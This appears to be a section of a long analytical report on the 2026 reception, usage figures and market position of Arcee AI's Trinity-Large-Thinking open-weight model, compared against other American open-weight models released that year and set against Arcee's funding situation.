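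*Tiny startup Arcee AI built a 400B open source LLM from scratch* quotes Atkins as saying in January that the only way to win users was "to have the best open-weight model", which implies that patriotism would not be enough. Trinity-Large-Thinking was not the best, even on the benchmarks Arcee chose. Its most likely customers were companies that could not use the Chinese models that scored higher, and developers who cared more about a low price than a high score.

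## How the release was received and used

Trinity-Large-Thinking was received warmly in April 2026, though much of the praise came from people who already wanted an American open model to succeed. The more than three trillion tokens of traffic that Arcee could cite came from Preview, which had been free, and the new model never attracted nearly as much.

### Press coverage

VentureBeat was the most enthusiastic, calling Arcee's bet on one training run "a masterclass in capital efficiency" and recommending the model as "the premier choice" for organisations building agents. The accompanying table had mistakes. In the row for PinchBench, the test of personal agents, it listed gpt-oss-120b's score on a different test, IFBench. The same row gave Google's new Gemma 4 a score of 93.3, which would put it ahead of Trinity. Claude Opus 4.6 had the same score, so somebody probably copied it into the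 wrong column.

The Decoder wrote in an equally flattering headline that the model "rivals Claude Opus in agent tasks", but warned in the article that Trinity fell well behind in general reasoning. It was also more careful about popularity, attributing the ranking it reported to Arcee.

Both outlets relied on Arcee's benchmark results and did not report trying the model themselves. Like TechCrunch, which had called Arcee a "tiny startup" in a January headline, they were drawn to the story of a small company risking much of its money. That story was a fair reason to cover the release, but it gave developers little help in deciding whether to use the model.

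### Supporters with an interest in Arcee

The best-known endorsement came from Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face. He told VentureBeat that start-ups might be the ones to lead American open-source AI, and added, "Arcee shows that it's possible!" VentureBeat did not mention that he had invested in Arcee. Kaminer had named him in 2024 among the backers of its $5.5 million seed round.

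Delangue would probably have welcomed the model anyway, since Hugging Face benefits from any popular open model. But the two companies soon had a larger business relationship. On 9 June, Atkins (2026) announced a "multi-million-dollar" partnership in *Why we made Hugging Face the home for everything we build*. Arcee would keep all its models, datasets and records of agents' work on Hugging Face, including the private ones. Arcee appears to be the paying customer, since it was replacing Amazon's storage service with Hugging Face's, according to Plushcap's *Arcee Becomes the First Major American AI Lab to Replace AWS S3*, a summary of a post by Delangue, Atkins and McQuade.

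Nvidia made the chips on which Arcee trained Trinity, and it published a customer story that repeated Arcee's main claims about scores, price and popularity. Nvidia also quoted Johannes Hagemann, chief technology officer of Prime Intellect, who called Arcee "an exceptional partner". Prime Intellect had supplied the training cluster, and Hagemann co-wrote Trinity's technical report. In September, Fortune's *Hugging Face goes from a scrappy startup named after an emoji* (2026) covered Nvidia's $13 billion acquisition of Hugging Face, a deal that linked two of Arcee's most prominent supporters.

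Kilo, which makes PinchBench and had offered Preview to its users for free, also promoted the release. Its post on the Product Hunt page *Trinity Large Thinking by Arcee* said "the open-source landscape has just shifted" and cited the model's second place on PinchBench.

In January, Nathan Lambert interviewed Arcee's leaders for his newsletter, Interconnects, and *Arcee AI goes all in on open models* praised the company for releasing "true base models". He had no announced role at Arcee then, although he was already campaigning for more American open models. According to Plushcap, which tracks technology companies' posts, Arcee announced on 10 June that he was joining as a research adviser, so his opinions of the company since then are those of an insider.

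Nearly everyone who praised the release by name had some stake in Arcee's success, so their endorsements are weak evidence that the model was good. That doesn't make the praise insincere, since people often invest in a company, or work with it, because they admire it.

### Developers who discussed it

Arcee's announcement on X drew about 727,000 views, nearly three times as many as its January announcement of Preview. VentureBeat described developers' reaction as "largely positive" and said researchers on X liked the "insanely cheap" price, which they expected to help people who build agents.

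The discussion on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, was short and more mixed. One commenter called the price "crazy affordable", then wondered about instead trying a model from StepFun, a Chinese company. Another congratulated Arcee on releasing one of the first high-performing American models with fully open weights. Others named earlier ones, including Llama 3, gpt-oss and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.

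The most substantial criticism came from the developer on whose database test Thinking had scored slightly lower than Preview. The developer pointed to Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade-2, which has only 30 billion parameters, to show what heavier post-training could do. It solved 21 of the 25 tasks, while its base model solved 12. If light post-training caused Trinity's weakness, Arcee could fix it without another expensive pretraining run.

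Another commenter was puzzled by Arcee's repeated warnings to keep the model's reasoning in the conversation. This person was building an agent program that shows the model the current state of its files and terminals as well as the message history. A model that needs its old reasoning in a particular place might not suit such a program.

Part of the thread then turned to small models. One person was impressed that a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters came within two points of Claude Opus on the database test while running on a laptop. Trinity is far too large to run on one. At 16 bits per weight, its parameters take up about 800 gigabytes, enough to fill ten H100 chips before the model processes any text. Hobbyists therefore had little reason to prefer it, whatever they thought of its origin.

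### Preview's 3.37 trillion tokens

Preview was used heavily in the two months before Thinking came out. It became one of the ten most used models on OpenRouter about ten days after its release on 27 January, and one of the top five at the beginning of March. On its busiest days, such as 1 March, it processed more than 80.6 billion tokens. Atkins put the total for the first two months at 3.37 trillion, an average of about 56 billion a day.

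These totals include the text a model reads as well as the text it writes, and agents read far more than they write. An early snapshot of OpenRouter's page for Thinking showed 425 million input tokens, 6.5 million reasoning tokens and 4.4 million answer tokens, so the model had written only 2.5% of the total. If Preview's traffic was similar, it wrote fewer than 100 billion of its 3.37 trillion tokens. This way of counting makes the totals sound more impressive than they are, but it does not distort the rankings much because it applies to the other models on OpenRouter too.

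Arcee's announcements suggest that Preview's usage had stopped growing before Thinking arrived. Preview had passed one trillion tokens by 19 February and two trillion around 3 March, and it had reached almost three trillion by 17 March, a rate of roughly 70 to 80 billion a day from late February. It added only about 400 billion in the rest of March, or between 25 and 40 billion a day. These rates are rough because the announcements may have come a few days after the milestones.

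Users may have been losing interest, or Arcee may have had too few chips to serve them. The company had struggled to meet demand since February, when Preview's service became overloaded and staff worked through the night to add capacity. On 1 April it again told users that high demand was slowing the model.

Atkins also wrote that Preview was the "#1 most used open model in the U.S. and #4 globally" in OpenRouter's OpenClaw collection. OpenRouter's *Top AI Models Used by OpenClaw* says the list ranks models by the tokens that OpenClaw users send through OpenRouter over 30 days. The list leaves out people who connect OpenClaw directly to a developer's service or run a model on their own machines. OpenRouter cautions that the ranking reflects adoption, not quality.

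The list ranks models and does not separate users by country, so "in the U.S." most likely means that Preview ranked first among American-made open models. VentureBeat did not mention OpenClaw and reported that Preview was the most used open model in the United States across all of OpenRouter.

That broader claim may also have been true for a while. In late February, OpenRouter ranked Preview ninth among all models with 485 billion tokens, apparently for one week, and none of the seven models immediately above it was an American open model. Three of them were the Chinese open models Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2, which each had between 774 and 878 billion. Preview therefore had more than half the traffic of each, although few people had heard of the company behind it in December.

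### How much free access explains

OpenRouter listed the model as "Trinity Large Preview (free)". Preview's first 3.37 trillion tokens would have cost its users about $900,000 at the prices Arcee later charged for Thinking, with the same split between input and output tokens. Running an agent all day is expensive, and OpenRouter's advice to OpenClaw users mentions free models as an option.

Timing helped too. OpenClaw became popular in late January, almost exactly when Arcee released Preview, as the company pointed out in March. Thousands of people were looking for a model to run their new agents, and Preview was large and free.

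Arcee found it hard to end the free service. Atkins promised on 1 April to keep Preview free on OpenRouter, though with less hardware. On 9 April Arcee said it would close the service on 22 April. On 23 April it announced in a post about price changes that Preview was "here to stay". It finally announced the closure on 21 May.

Usage of Trinity-Large-Thinking gives some idea of what happened when users had to pay. Arcee made the model free in OpenClaw for the first five days and normally charged for it after that. NVIDIA reported that in less than three weeks it had processed 55.2 billion tokens on Kilo Code, Kilo's programming agent, and 25.6 billion on OpenClaw. The total, 80.8 billion, is about what Trinity-Large-Preview had served on its busiest day.

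The table below combines these figures with later ones from OpenRouter. The daily averages are approximate, and the April figure covers only two programs, so it may miss other traffic.

| Version and period | Tokens | Average per day | Price to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preview, first two months | 3.37 trillion | 56 billion | Free |
| Preview, a week in late February | 485 billion | 69 billion | Free |
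| Thinking, first three weeks, Kilo Code and OpenClaw only | 80.8 billion | 4 billion | Free in OpenClaw for five days |
| Thinking, a week in May, free version | 5.8 billion | 0.8 billion | Free |
| Thinking, a week around late May, paid version | 3.1 to 3.8 billion | 0.5 billion | About $0.22 input, $0.85 output per million |

The users who had made Preview famous had not become paying customers on OpenRouter, where the paid version of Thinking was processing less than 1% of Preview's late-February traffic. Two snapshots of the paid version's page showed 3.11 and 3.78 billion tokens a week. Even the higher figure would have brought in only around $1,000 a week, assuming again that users' agents mostly read text rather than generated it. Arcee also sold the model through its own service and could sign private contracts, so this was not its whole income.

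Price cannot be the only reason, though. Arcee made Thinking free on OpenRouter from 11 to 23 May, but the free version reached only 5.79 billion tokens a week. Twelve days may have been too short for people to move their agents to a model they would soon have to pay for. Developers also had other choices by then, and OpenClaw was no longer new.

Around May, OpenRouter showed OpenClaw users putting 885 billion tokens a month through Z.ai's GLM-5-Turbo and 859 billion through MiniMax-M2.7. At its early rate, Trinity-Large-Thinking's OpenClaw traffic would come to about 40 billion a month. GLM-5-Turbo cost more than four times as much per token as Trinity, and its weights were closed, so its users could not have chosen it for its price or openness. Presumably they found, or at least believed, that it worked better. Z.ai had designed it specifically for OpenClaw and similar agents, the market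 Arcee wanted.

Arcee also tried to win developers by offering credits to people building with Trinity, and by August it had cut the price of output tokens from $0.90 to $0.80 per million. OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, a similar program from Nous Research, made the model easy to select.

There is little sign that these efforts brought the traffic back. OpenRouter still listed a price for the model in September, but by November the model's page showed neither a price nor any traffic. This could mean that nobody was serving the model there any more, but OpenRouter gave no explanation.

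By December, OpenClaw users had largely stopped using Trinity, which was not among the ten models they ran most on OpenRouter. The tenth model processed 125 billion tokens in a month, as many as Trinity's Preview version used to process in two days. Eight of the ten came from Chinese developers, according to OpenRouter's *OpenClaw*, and StepFun's Step 5 Preview was first with about 3 trillion tokens. OpenClaw users still ran an American open model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which was sixth with 347 billion.

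### Downloads and work built on Trinity

OpenRouter's figures don't include companies that run the model on their own servers, the customers Arcee most wanted. Hugging Face downloads are a better sign of interest from that group. A September snapshot of Arcee's model card showed 3,978 downloads in the previous month and ten demonstration apps on Hugging Face that used the model.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had 410,100 downloads at about the same time, roughly a hundred times as many as Trinity, according to Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*. The comparison is unfair to Trinity because GLM-5.3 had come out on 4 September, and new models draw the most attention. But not all new models are downloaded widely. K2-Horizon, a 375-billion-parameter model from the research institute IFM, came out the same day under the licence Trinity had used in April and had only about 1,200 downloads. Trinity's downloads look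 ordinary for a large model from a little-known developer, though far below those of a leading Chinese model.

The true number of downloads is probably higher, because most people who run a model this large choose a compressed version, and Hugging Face counts those separately. Download counts are too crude to show how many companies were using Trinity, but this figure doesn't suggest that many were using it without public knowledge.

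Dell offers Trinity-Large-Thinking through its section of Hugging Face to customers with their own Dell servers, and NVIDIA said that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services would soon offer Trinity models. No well-known company appears to have said publicly that it relies on Trinity-Large-Thinking, as Airbnb had said of Qwen.

The clearest example of outside work on a Trinity model used the much smaller Mini. Loka, a consulting company, trained Mini to read summaries of medical papers and identify how drugs and proteins interact. It used reinforcement learning with answers that a program can check, a method that requires the model to make thousands of attempts at each training step. Loka picked Mini because its few active parameters reduced the computation needed for those attempts, according to *Post-Training an Open MoE Model to Extract Drug-Protein Relations*.

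*Teaching an Open Model to Do Science* (Jakimovski, Kovachovska and Panahi, 2026) described a more ambitious second project. Arcee, Prime Intellect, Loka and Amazon's cloud division built two training environments in which Mini learned to investigate scientific questions with software tools and return work that another researcher could check. But Arcee and its computing partner took part, and Panahi is also an author of Trinity's technical report, so the project is weak evidence of outside demand.

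Researchers do not appear to have published a study built on TrueBase, the early copy of Trinity Large that Arcee released for them, most likely because of its size. A university group that wants to compare a model before and after training on instruction data needs far less compute to do so with a small one, and Arcee had released similar early copies of Nano and Mini in December 2025.

By the summer Arcee was no longer relying on Trinity alone. On 13 August it began selling access to other developers' open models through its own service, arguing in *Arcee Open Models API* that no single model suits every user. The list included the Chinese models DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and Inkling Small from the American company Thinking Machines. Arcee added GLM-5.3 within three weeks. Some customers who would not send data to China may accept Chinese models run by an American company, so the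 new service need not contradict what Arcee had said about demand. Still, the cheapest model on the service was now DeepSeek V4 Flash, at $0.28 per million output tokens, compared with $0.80 for Trinity-Large-Thinking.

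## Other American open-weight models of 2026

Trinity-Large-Thinking had American competition from the start. Nvidia already had an open model that scored higher on Artificial Analysis's index, and Google released Gemma 4 the same week. Bigger companies and better-funded start-ups released more open models over the rest of the year. Nvidia released a much larger model in June, followed by Thinking Machines and Poolside in July, Meta in August and October, Reflection AI in October and Amazon on 1 December.

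### The claim to be the strongest outside China

Atkins wrote that Trinity was the strongest open model from outside China "on many axes", but some of the press, including Data Phoenix, dropped the qualifier. Data Phoenix assumed that the claim rested on Arcee's benchmark results, which included no other open model from outside China.

The ten-test version of the Artificial Analysis index, introduced in January 2026, allows a fairer comparison. The scores below come from Artificial Analysis' *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra released* (2026), except for Trinity's, which dates from May. gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron 3 Super each had the same score in March as in June, so the scale probably didn't change in between.

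| Model | Release | Total parameters | Active parameters | Licence | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 120 billion | 5.1 billion | Apache 2.0 | 33.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Super (Nvidia) | March 2026 | 120 billion | 12 billion | Nvidia's own, permissive | 36.0 |
| Trinity-Large-Thinking (Arcee) | 1 April 2026 | 400 billion | 13 billion | Apache 2.0, later OpenMDW-1.1 | 31.9 |
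| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | April 2026 | 31 billion | 31 billion | Apache 2.0 | 39.2 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) | June 2026 | 550 billion | 55 billion | OpenMDW-1.1 | 47.7 |

Two American models that anyone could download before 1 April therefore scored higher than Trinity. gpt-oss-120b's lead of 1.4 points is too small to mean much, but Nemotron 3 Super led by four points with less than a third of Trinity's total parameters.

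The main European candidate was Mistral Large 3, a 675-billion-parameter model that the Paris company released in December 2025. On 30 April, Artificial Analysis (2026) named Gemma 4 31B and Nemotron 3 Super as the two highest-scoring open models from outside China, so every Mistral model scored below 36. Mistral Large 3 was still much bigger than Trinity, and VentureBeat's claim that developers lacked a current open model of more than 400 billion parameters was true only of American models.

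An average score can hide a model's strengths, and Atkins's wording allowed for this. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss-120b lists 92.5 on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition without tools, 62.4 on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, and 80.1 on GPQA Diamond, which tests science. Arcee reported 96.3, 63.2 and 76.3 for Trinity. Trinity scored higher in mathematics and lower in science, and the 0.8-point difference on SWE-bench is small enough that a different test program could account for it.

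Trinity's clearest advantage was in customer service. Artificial Analysis measured it at 90.1% on Tau2-Telecom, compared with about 66% for gpt-oss-120b. The comparison on PinchBench is less clear because Nemotron 3 Super had the highest average in one March ranking and Trinity's average is missing.

So the claim was defensible for some kinds of agent work but wrong about overall ability. A developer who read only the shortened version would have been misled about what was available.

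Gemma 4, a family of small models, followed within days. Its largest model, with 31 billion parameters, scored seven points higher than Trinity. HyperAI Super Neural's *Open-Source Small LLMs Reach GPT‑5‑Level Intelligence*, a summary of a mid-April Artificial Analysis report, placed that model and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B close to GPT-5, OpenAI's closed flagship of the previous summer.

Gemma 4 31B is a dense model and needs about 2.4 times as much computation per token as Trinity. But at 16 bits per weight, it takes up 62 gigabytes and fits on a single H100, while Trinity's weights need ten. This smaller memory requirement matters more than the index to a company that wants to run a model on its own machines and has only moderate traffic. Trinity's sparse design is an advantage when many users keep a large cluster busy, but most of Arcee's intended customers did not have that much traffic.

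Trinity was arguably still better than its American rivals at some agent tasks until 4 June, nine weeks after its release, when Nvidia released Nemotron 3 Ultra. Artificial Analysis placed Ultra far ahead of the other American open models on both its index of agent work and its main index, where Ultra led Trinity by nearly 16 points.

### Nvidia's Nemotron 3

Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3 family comes in three sizes, Nano, Super and Ultra. Nano was released in December 2025. Artificial Analysis called Ultra the largest American open-weight release at the time, and it held that record for four months.

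Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in March that Nvidia had pretrained Nemotron 3 Super itself. The model scored 17 points more than the previous Nemotron Super, which Nvidia made by cutting down one of Meta's Llama models. VentureBeat's statement that Nvidia was releasing variants of Chinese models is true of some earlier models, such as the OpenReasoning-Nemotron models of 2025, which Nvidia fine-tuned from Qwen2.5, but it does not apply to the Nemotron 3 family.

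Nvidia also did most of Super's pretraining in NVFP4, a format with only 4 bits per number. Developers normally train with 16 bits per number and then compress the finished model, which makes it somewhat less accurate. A 4-bit number can take just 16 values, so NVFP4 divides the numbers into groups of 16 and stores a scaling factor with each group. A group of tiny weights and a group of large ones can then use the same 16 values at different scales.

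Ultra's weights would take up 1.1 terabytes at 16 bits, but only about 310 gigabytes if they were all stored in NVFP4. Artificial Analysis scored the 4-bit version only slightly lower, at 47.7 compared with 48.2 for the 16-bit version. Nvidia's recent chips have special circuits for NVFP4, so the format also gives customers a reason to buy those chips.

The models are also fast because most of the layers that connect a token to earlier text use a design called Mamba instead of attention. A Mamba layer reads the text in order and keeps a running summary of fixed size, so its work per token does not grow with the length of the text. A few attention layers remain for looking up exact details. Trinity uses local attention layers to limit the growth in work.

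The second choice is multi-token prediction. The model predicts the next token and drafts a few more, then checks the drafts in a single pass and keeps those before the first one it would not have generated itself. When the drafts are good, one pass produces several tokens.

According to *Open-Source Speed Demon*, Super generated about 442 tokens per second, compared with 278 for gpt-oss-120b. Artificial Analysis measured more than 400 tokens per second for Ultra, which is over four times the size of gpt-oss-120b.

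Artificial Analysis also tested how this speed affects the time an agent takes to finish a task. It ran each model on the technical tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 with limits of 10, 20, 50 and 100 turns. Each model received its limit at the start and a warning near the end, because models do worse when they are cut off without notice. The testers then estimated the time per task from the number of tokens generated, the model's speed and its tools' running time. Ultra had the shortest estimated time at all four limits, with competitive scores.

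The speed came from one deployment, which BlackBox AI ran before the release. Artificial Analysis did the evaluation in partnership with Nvidia. Ultra may run much slower from other providers or on older chips.

Ultra's other results were uneven. It scored 81.4% on IFBench, the test of following precise instructions on which Trinity scored between 52% and 56%, according to *Nvidia’s Nemotron Goes Big*. On a test of factual knowledge, it declined to answer 71% of the questions it could not answer correctly, where many models would guess. It scored only 3% on graduate-level physics research, no better than Super. The much smaller Gemma 4 31B scored about a point higher than Ultra in coding.

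According to Digital Applied (2026), Nvidia released training data and recipes for Ultra along with four sets of weights: the compressed model, the 16-bit model, the base model and a reward model, which judges answers during reinforcement learning. A team can use the base model, data and reward model to repeat or change parts of Nvidia's post-training, which nobody outside Arcee can do with Trinity.

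This probably still falls short of open source in the strict sense. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases in August and found that none supplied all the information about data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

### Four months of new entrants

Thinking Machines Lab released its first model, Inkling, in July. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded the company. Its first product was Tinker, a service for fine-tuning open models. Nous Research later used Inkling's answers to retrain Qwen. By December, Thinking Machines also had Inkling 2 Small, one of the best American open models at the time.

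In the same month, Poolside, which makes models for programming, released Laguna S 2.1, the newest version of its open-weight family. 凤凰网's *美媒揭美国AI最尴尬一幕* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal article, quoted Poolside co-founder Jason Warner as saying that there was a huge appetite for a leading open model from an American company. Nvidia had invested in Poolside, Thinking Machines and Reflection AI, all competitors to its own Nemotron.

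Mozilla wrote in September that a major American laboratory had returned to open weights within the previous six weeks. This was most likely Meta, which on 10 August released Muse Glimmer, its first open model since retreating from Llama (SiliconANGLE, *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters*, 2026).

Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters and an Apache 2.0 licence. Meta designed it for agents that run all day on the user's own computer. *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026) reports that a single consumer graphics card is enough to run it. The weights must be compressed to fit, since they take up 60 gigabytes at 16 bits each but about 15 at 4 bits. Arcee had also aimed at always-on agents, but Muse Glimmer's users don't pay for tokens because they run the model themselves.

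Reflection AI released Beam on 5 October. Two former Google DeepMind researchers, Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, founded the New York company in March 2024. Nusca (2026) reported in *The U.S. has a new horse in the race* that Reflection had positioned Beam as a "workhorse" for companies, public bodies and developers. Reflection had agreed in May to supply models to the US Departments of Energy and War.

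Reflection emphasised efficiency. It used a large amount of reinforcement learning to make Beam reach an answer in fewer tokens, and said the model was three to four times as efficient as other open models from Western companies. Trinity was weak in this respect, generating far more tokens than most models.

In Reflection's own tests, Beam scored about as well as GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. By then, Z.ai had replaced GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3.

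Ten days later Meta released Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active. It processes images as well as text and has a context window of a million tokens, about four times Trinity's. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) makes a claim similar to Arcee's in April, but without the qualifier and only about American models.

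The claim was fair with respect to Beam. Amazon later compared the two models on 12 tests, either running them itself or taking their scores from public leaderboards. Muse Spark Open won nine, tied one and lost two. It beat Nemotron 3 Ultra on all 12.

According to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), Muse Spark Open is a version of an existing model, Muse Spark 1.2, which Meta had first offered through its own products. Meta gave the open version extra safety training because it can no longer filter people's requests once they have the weights. It also published software for fine-tuning the model on example answers and by reinforcement learning, along with faster kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. Individual kernels ran up to 3.95 times as fast, but the whole model ran only 3% faster on AMD's MI350 chip.

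Meta advertised that the model runs on two Apple Mac Studio desktop computers. At 8 bits per weight, the parameters take up 816 gigabytes, which fits in the computers' combined 1,024 gigabytes of memory. For each token, the computers have to read the 42 billion active parameters, or 42 gigabytes, which takes 35 milliseconds at Apple's figure of 1.2 terabytes per second. The model can therefore generate at most about 29 tokens per second if the computers work in turn. This is fast enough for one person reading the answers, but slow for an agent that writes thousands of tokens before it acts.

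The licence for Muse Spark Open is less generous than Meta's announcement. It has what Meta calls limited commercial terms, under which "many developers" can use the model for free, which implies that some cannot. Chen (2026) also pointed to the conditions in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*. Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that a stronger model, Muse Wonder, stayed closed.

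OpenAI had filled the gap in American open-weight models after Llama 4, but left it to others within a year. Artificial Analysis still used gpt-oss-120b to represent the company in June 2026. The releases that OpenAI listed from late September to early November were all closed, and Amazon's comparison in December included no open model from OpenAI.

### Amazon's Ergo and the position in December

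Amazon released Ergo on 1 December, the first open-weight model it had developed itself. Like Trinity, it has 256 experts, but it uses eight per token, while Trinity uses four. According to TrustList's *Ergo*, it has 1.1 trillion parameters, of which 55 billion are active. Its context is about a million tokens. It cannot process images, so it is unsuitable for agents that work by looking at a screen.

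Amazon (2026) said Ergo ranked first among American open models on all seven coding tests it reported. Three of the seven are Amazon's own, drawn from work in its businesses, and Amazon kept their data out of Ergo's training. That prevents memorised answers, but a model Amazon designed for its kind of work would probably do well on them anyway. Ergo beat Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on all three of Amazon's tests but only one of the four public ones.

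Among American models, however, Ergo's lead is just as clear on the public tests. The table compares it with the other open models from outside China that Amazon included. Artificial Analysis runs AutomationBench-AA and Briefcase-AA, which test office work, so those scores are independent of Amazon. Briefcase-AA scores are Elo ratings, as in chess. Amazon ran DeepSWE, a public test of software engineering, and AI SWE, its own test.

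| Model | AutomationBench-AA | Briefcase-AA | DeepSWE | AI SWE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ergo (Amazon) | 70.0 | 1615 | 74.2 | 65.4 |
| Mistral Large 4 (Mistral) | 57.8 | 1347 | 59.1 | 39.4 |
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | 45.6 | 1527 | 67.3 | 51.3 |
| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | 49.7 | 1281 | 56.6 | 28.1 |
| Beam (Reflection AI) | 48.5 | 976 | 42.0 | 26.4 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) | 3.0 | 879 | 3.7 | 4.1 |

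Nemotron 3 Ultra had been the best American open model six months earlier, but it could hardly do these tasks. Amazon might have used a setup that did not suit the model, but Artificial Analysis also got a score of only 3.0. The newer tests require long chains of correct steps, so a model that makes a mistake every few steps fails almost all of them.

Amazon did not include Trinity. Ultra was so far ahead of Trinity in June that Trinity would most likely have scored near zero on the same tests. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists AutomationBench-AA and Briefcase-AA among the tests in its autumn index, on which Trinity scored 11.

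Inkling 2 Small and Muse Spark Open both scored higher than Ergo on GDPval-AA, a test of professional work. EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026) reported that Ergo scored 1,108 in the Agent Arena ranking, only four points more than Inkling 2 Small, and that Inkling was better at general conversation. Still, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) also found Ergo first among American open models, with 323 on an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparing models over time.

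The Next Web reported in October that the French company Mistral had released the weights of Mistral Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters. It beat Muse Spark Open on all 12 tests in Amazon's comparison, so Meta's lead among models from outside China lasted about two weeks at most. Against Inkling 2 Small, it won six tests and lost six. Mistral Large 4 may well have been the strongest open model from outside China until Ergo came out.

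Ergo also threatened Trinity's remaining advantage, its price. Amazon charged $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, about four times as much as Arcee, but only $0.03 per million for repeated input, which makes up most of an agent's input. The ten-call task that cost 4.4 cents with Trinity at Arcee's April list price would cost 5.7 cents with Ergo, because about 117,000 of its 140,000 input tokens are repeats.

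A similar discount would cut Trinity's cost to under two cents, making it much cheaper again, but only by a few cents per task, and Ergo completes far more tasks. In Amazon's AI SWE test, Ergo cost $1.41 per attempt and succeeded 65.4% of the time, or about $2.16 per solved task, compared with about $2.70 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 85.3%, but Ergo cost about a tenth as much, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026).

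Running Ergo independently of Amazon is harder. The smallest published version takes up 626 gigabytes, nearly filling the 640 gigabytes of memory on a standard server with eight H100 chips and leaving little room for the text being processed. Amazon also optimised the model for its own chips. TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), said it was unclear how easily customers could initially run it elsewhere.

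### Why each company gave its weights away

Nvidia has the simplest motive, because it sells most of the chips that companies need to run open models. It also benefits from having many independent customers. If everyone bought AI from a few large suppliers, those suppliers would have more power over Nvidia, and Google and Amazon already make their own chips. Nvidia does not need to earn anything from Nemotron, so it loses little by publishing the model's data and methods. This is probably why it disclosed more than any of the others.

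Amazon earns money when customers rent its computers. It can let people download Ergo and still expect many to use it on Amazon's service, because a model of that size is expensive to host. A successful Ergo would also increase use of Amazon's own chips. Amazon therefore has good reason to publish the weights, but less reason than Nvidia to make the model run well everywhere.

Google and Meta treat open models as a supplement to closed ones. Google's Gemma models are too small to replace its closed Gemini models. Meta published Muse Spark only after it had a stronger model to keep closed. Users have no assurance that either company's best model will ever be open. Meta had already changed course twice in about 18 months, so a company that built on Llama has reason to hesitate before building on Muse.

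Reflection, Thinking Machines and Poolside have no chip, cloud or advertising business, so they need paying customers for their models, though large investors gave them more time to find those customers than Arcee had. Reflection's government contracts and its emphasis on low running costs suggest that it wants to supply organisations that cannot use Chinese models, the same buyers Arcee had identified in 2025.

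The new American models take away some of the reason for Arcee's customisation clients to choose Trinity, but Arcee can also customise Nemotron or Gemma. The shortage of acceptable models that had pushed it into pretraining was therefore over by December, although it still could not get complete knowledge of the training data from most of these companies.

Mozilla's survey suggests that developers want such help. Open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, which Mozilla attributed more to tools and operations than to quality. Of 1,411 developers, 27% named high computing costs as a challenge, 23% deploying and hosting a model, about 18% fine-tuning and customisation, and 17% poor performance. Amazon is better placed to solve the first two problems than Arcee, a company of 30 people. Arcee specialises in fine-tuning and customisation, a smaller market but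 one that does not depend on having the best model.

Trinity's licence also gave Arcee some advantage over Meta and Amazon. Those companies wrote their own licences for Muse Spark Open and Ergo, the year's two largest American models, so a company's lawyers have to study each one. Nemotron 3 Ultra and Trinity both used the permissive OpenMDW-1.1 licence. A buyer who insisted on those terms in a large American model could choose either, but Nvidia's was stronger, came with its training data and had the backing of a financially secure company.

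## Investors and the US government, June to December 2026

Arcee had perhaps $10 million left when it released Trinity Large in January 2026, and few of Preview's users later paid for Trinity-Large-Thinking. The company could not train a larger model without new money. By September it had raised at least $150 million and agreed to build a scientific model with the US Department of Energy.

### Earning money from a free model

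A company that publishes its weights can still charge for running the model. Few customers own the ten H100 chips needed to hold Trinity's weights, so most would pay by the token to use someone else's chips. But a permissive licence lets any cloud company host the same model without paying to train it, and competition between hosts pushes the price towards the cost of the chips and electricity.

Arcee would also need enormous volume to recover its spending through hosting at its prices. Preview's first two months of traffic would have earned about $900,000 at the prices Arcee later charged for Thinking, or $5.4 million a year. At that rate, Arcee would have needed nearly four years to recover the $20 million it spent on its first four models, even with no serving costs.

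A customisation business would be harder for a rival to copy, because Arcee knows what data went into its models and how it trained them. Arcee began in this business, but its engineers did the work client by client, so income could grow only as fast as the staff. In January, TBPN Digest's *Arcee AI launches 400B-parameter sovereign US language model* (2026) described a plan to sell tools for customers to customise models themselves, on hardware Arcee provides. Thinking Machines' Tinker was already such a service.

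Support is the other usual source of income. Red Hat built a large business by maintaining Linux, which is free, for companies that wanted help when it failed. Arcee has sold something similar since at least 2024, when, according to VentureBeat's *Small Language Models Rising as Arcee AI lands $24M Series A* (2024), it offered a hosted service and Arcee Enterprise, which runs in a customer's private cloud. Banks and hospitals might well pay for this, but they take a long time to sign contracts.

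### Why most venture firms declined

McQuade told the Wall Street Journal that nearly every leading venture firm had turned Arcee down. He had expected more interest, and said he had probably spoken to every venture fund that appears on X. The newspaper's report, which 凤凰网 summarised on 2 August, described American open-weight start-ups struggling to raise money as calls grew for an American answer to Chinese models.

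Many investors doubted that a company could earn real revenue from a model it gives away. Others feared that a successful open model would damage OpenAI and Anthropic, in which they had already invested. Joe Floyd, a partner at Emergence Capital who had backed Arcee early and was helping it raise money, said he heard the second concern repeatedly.

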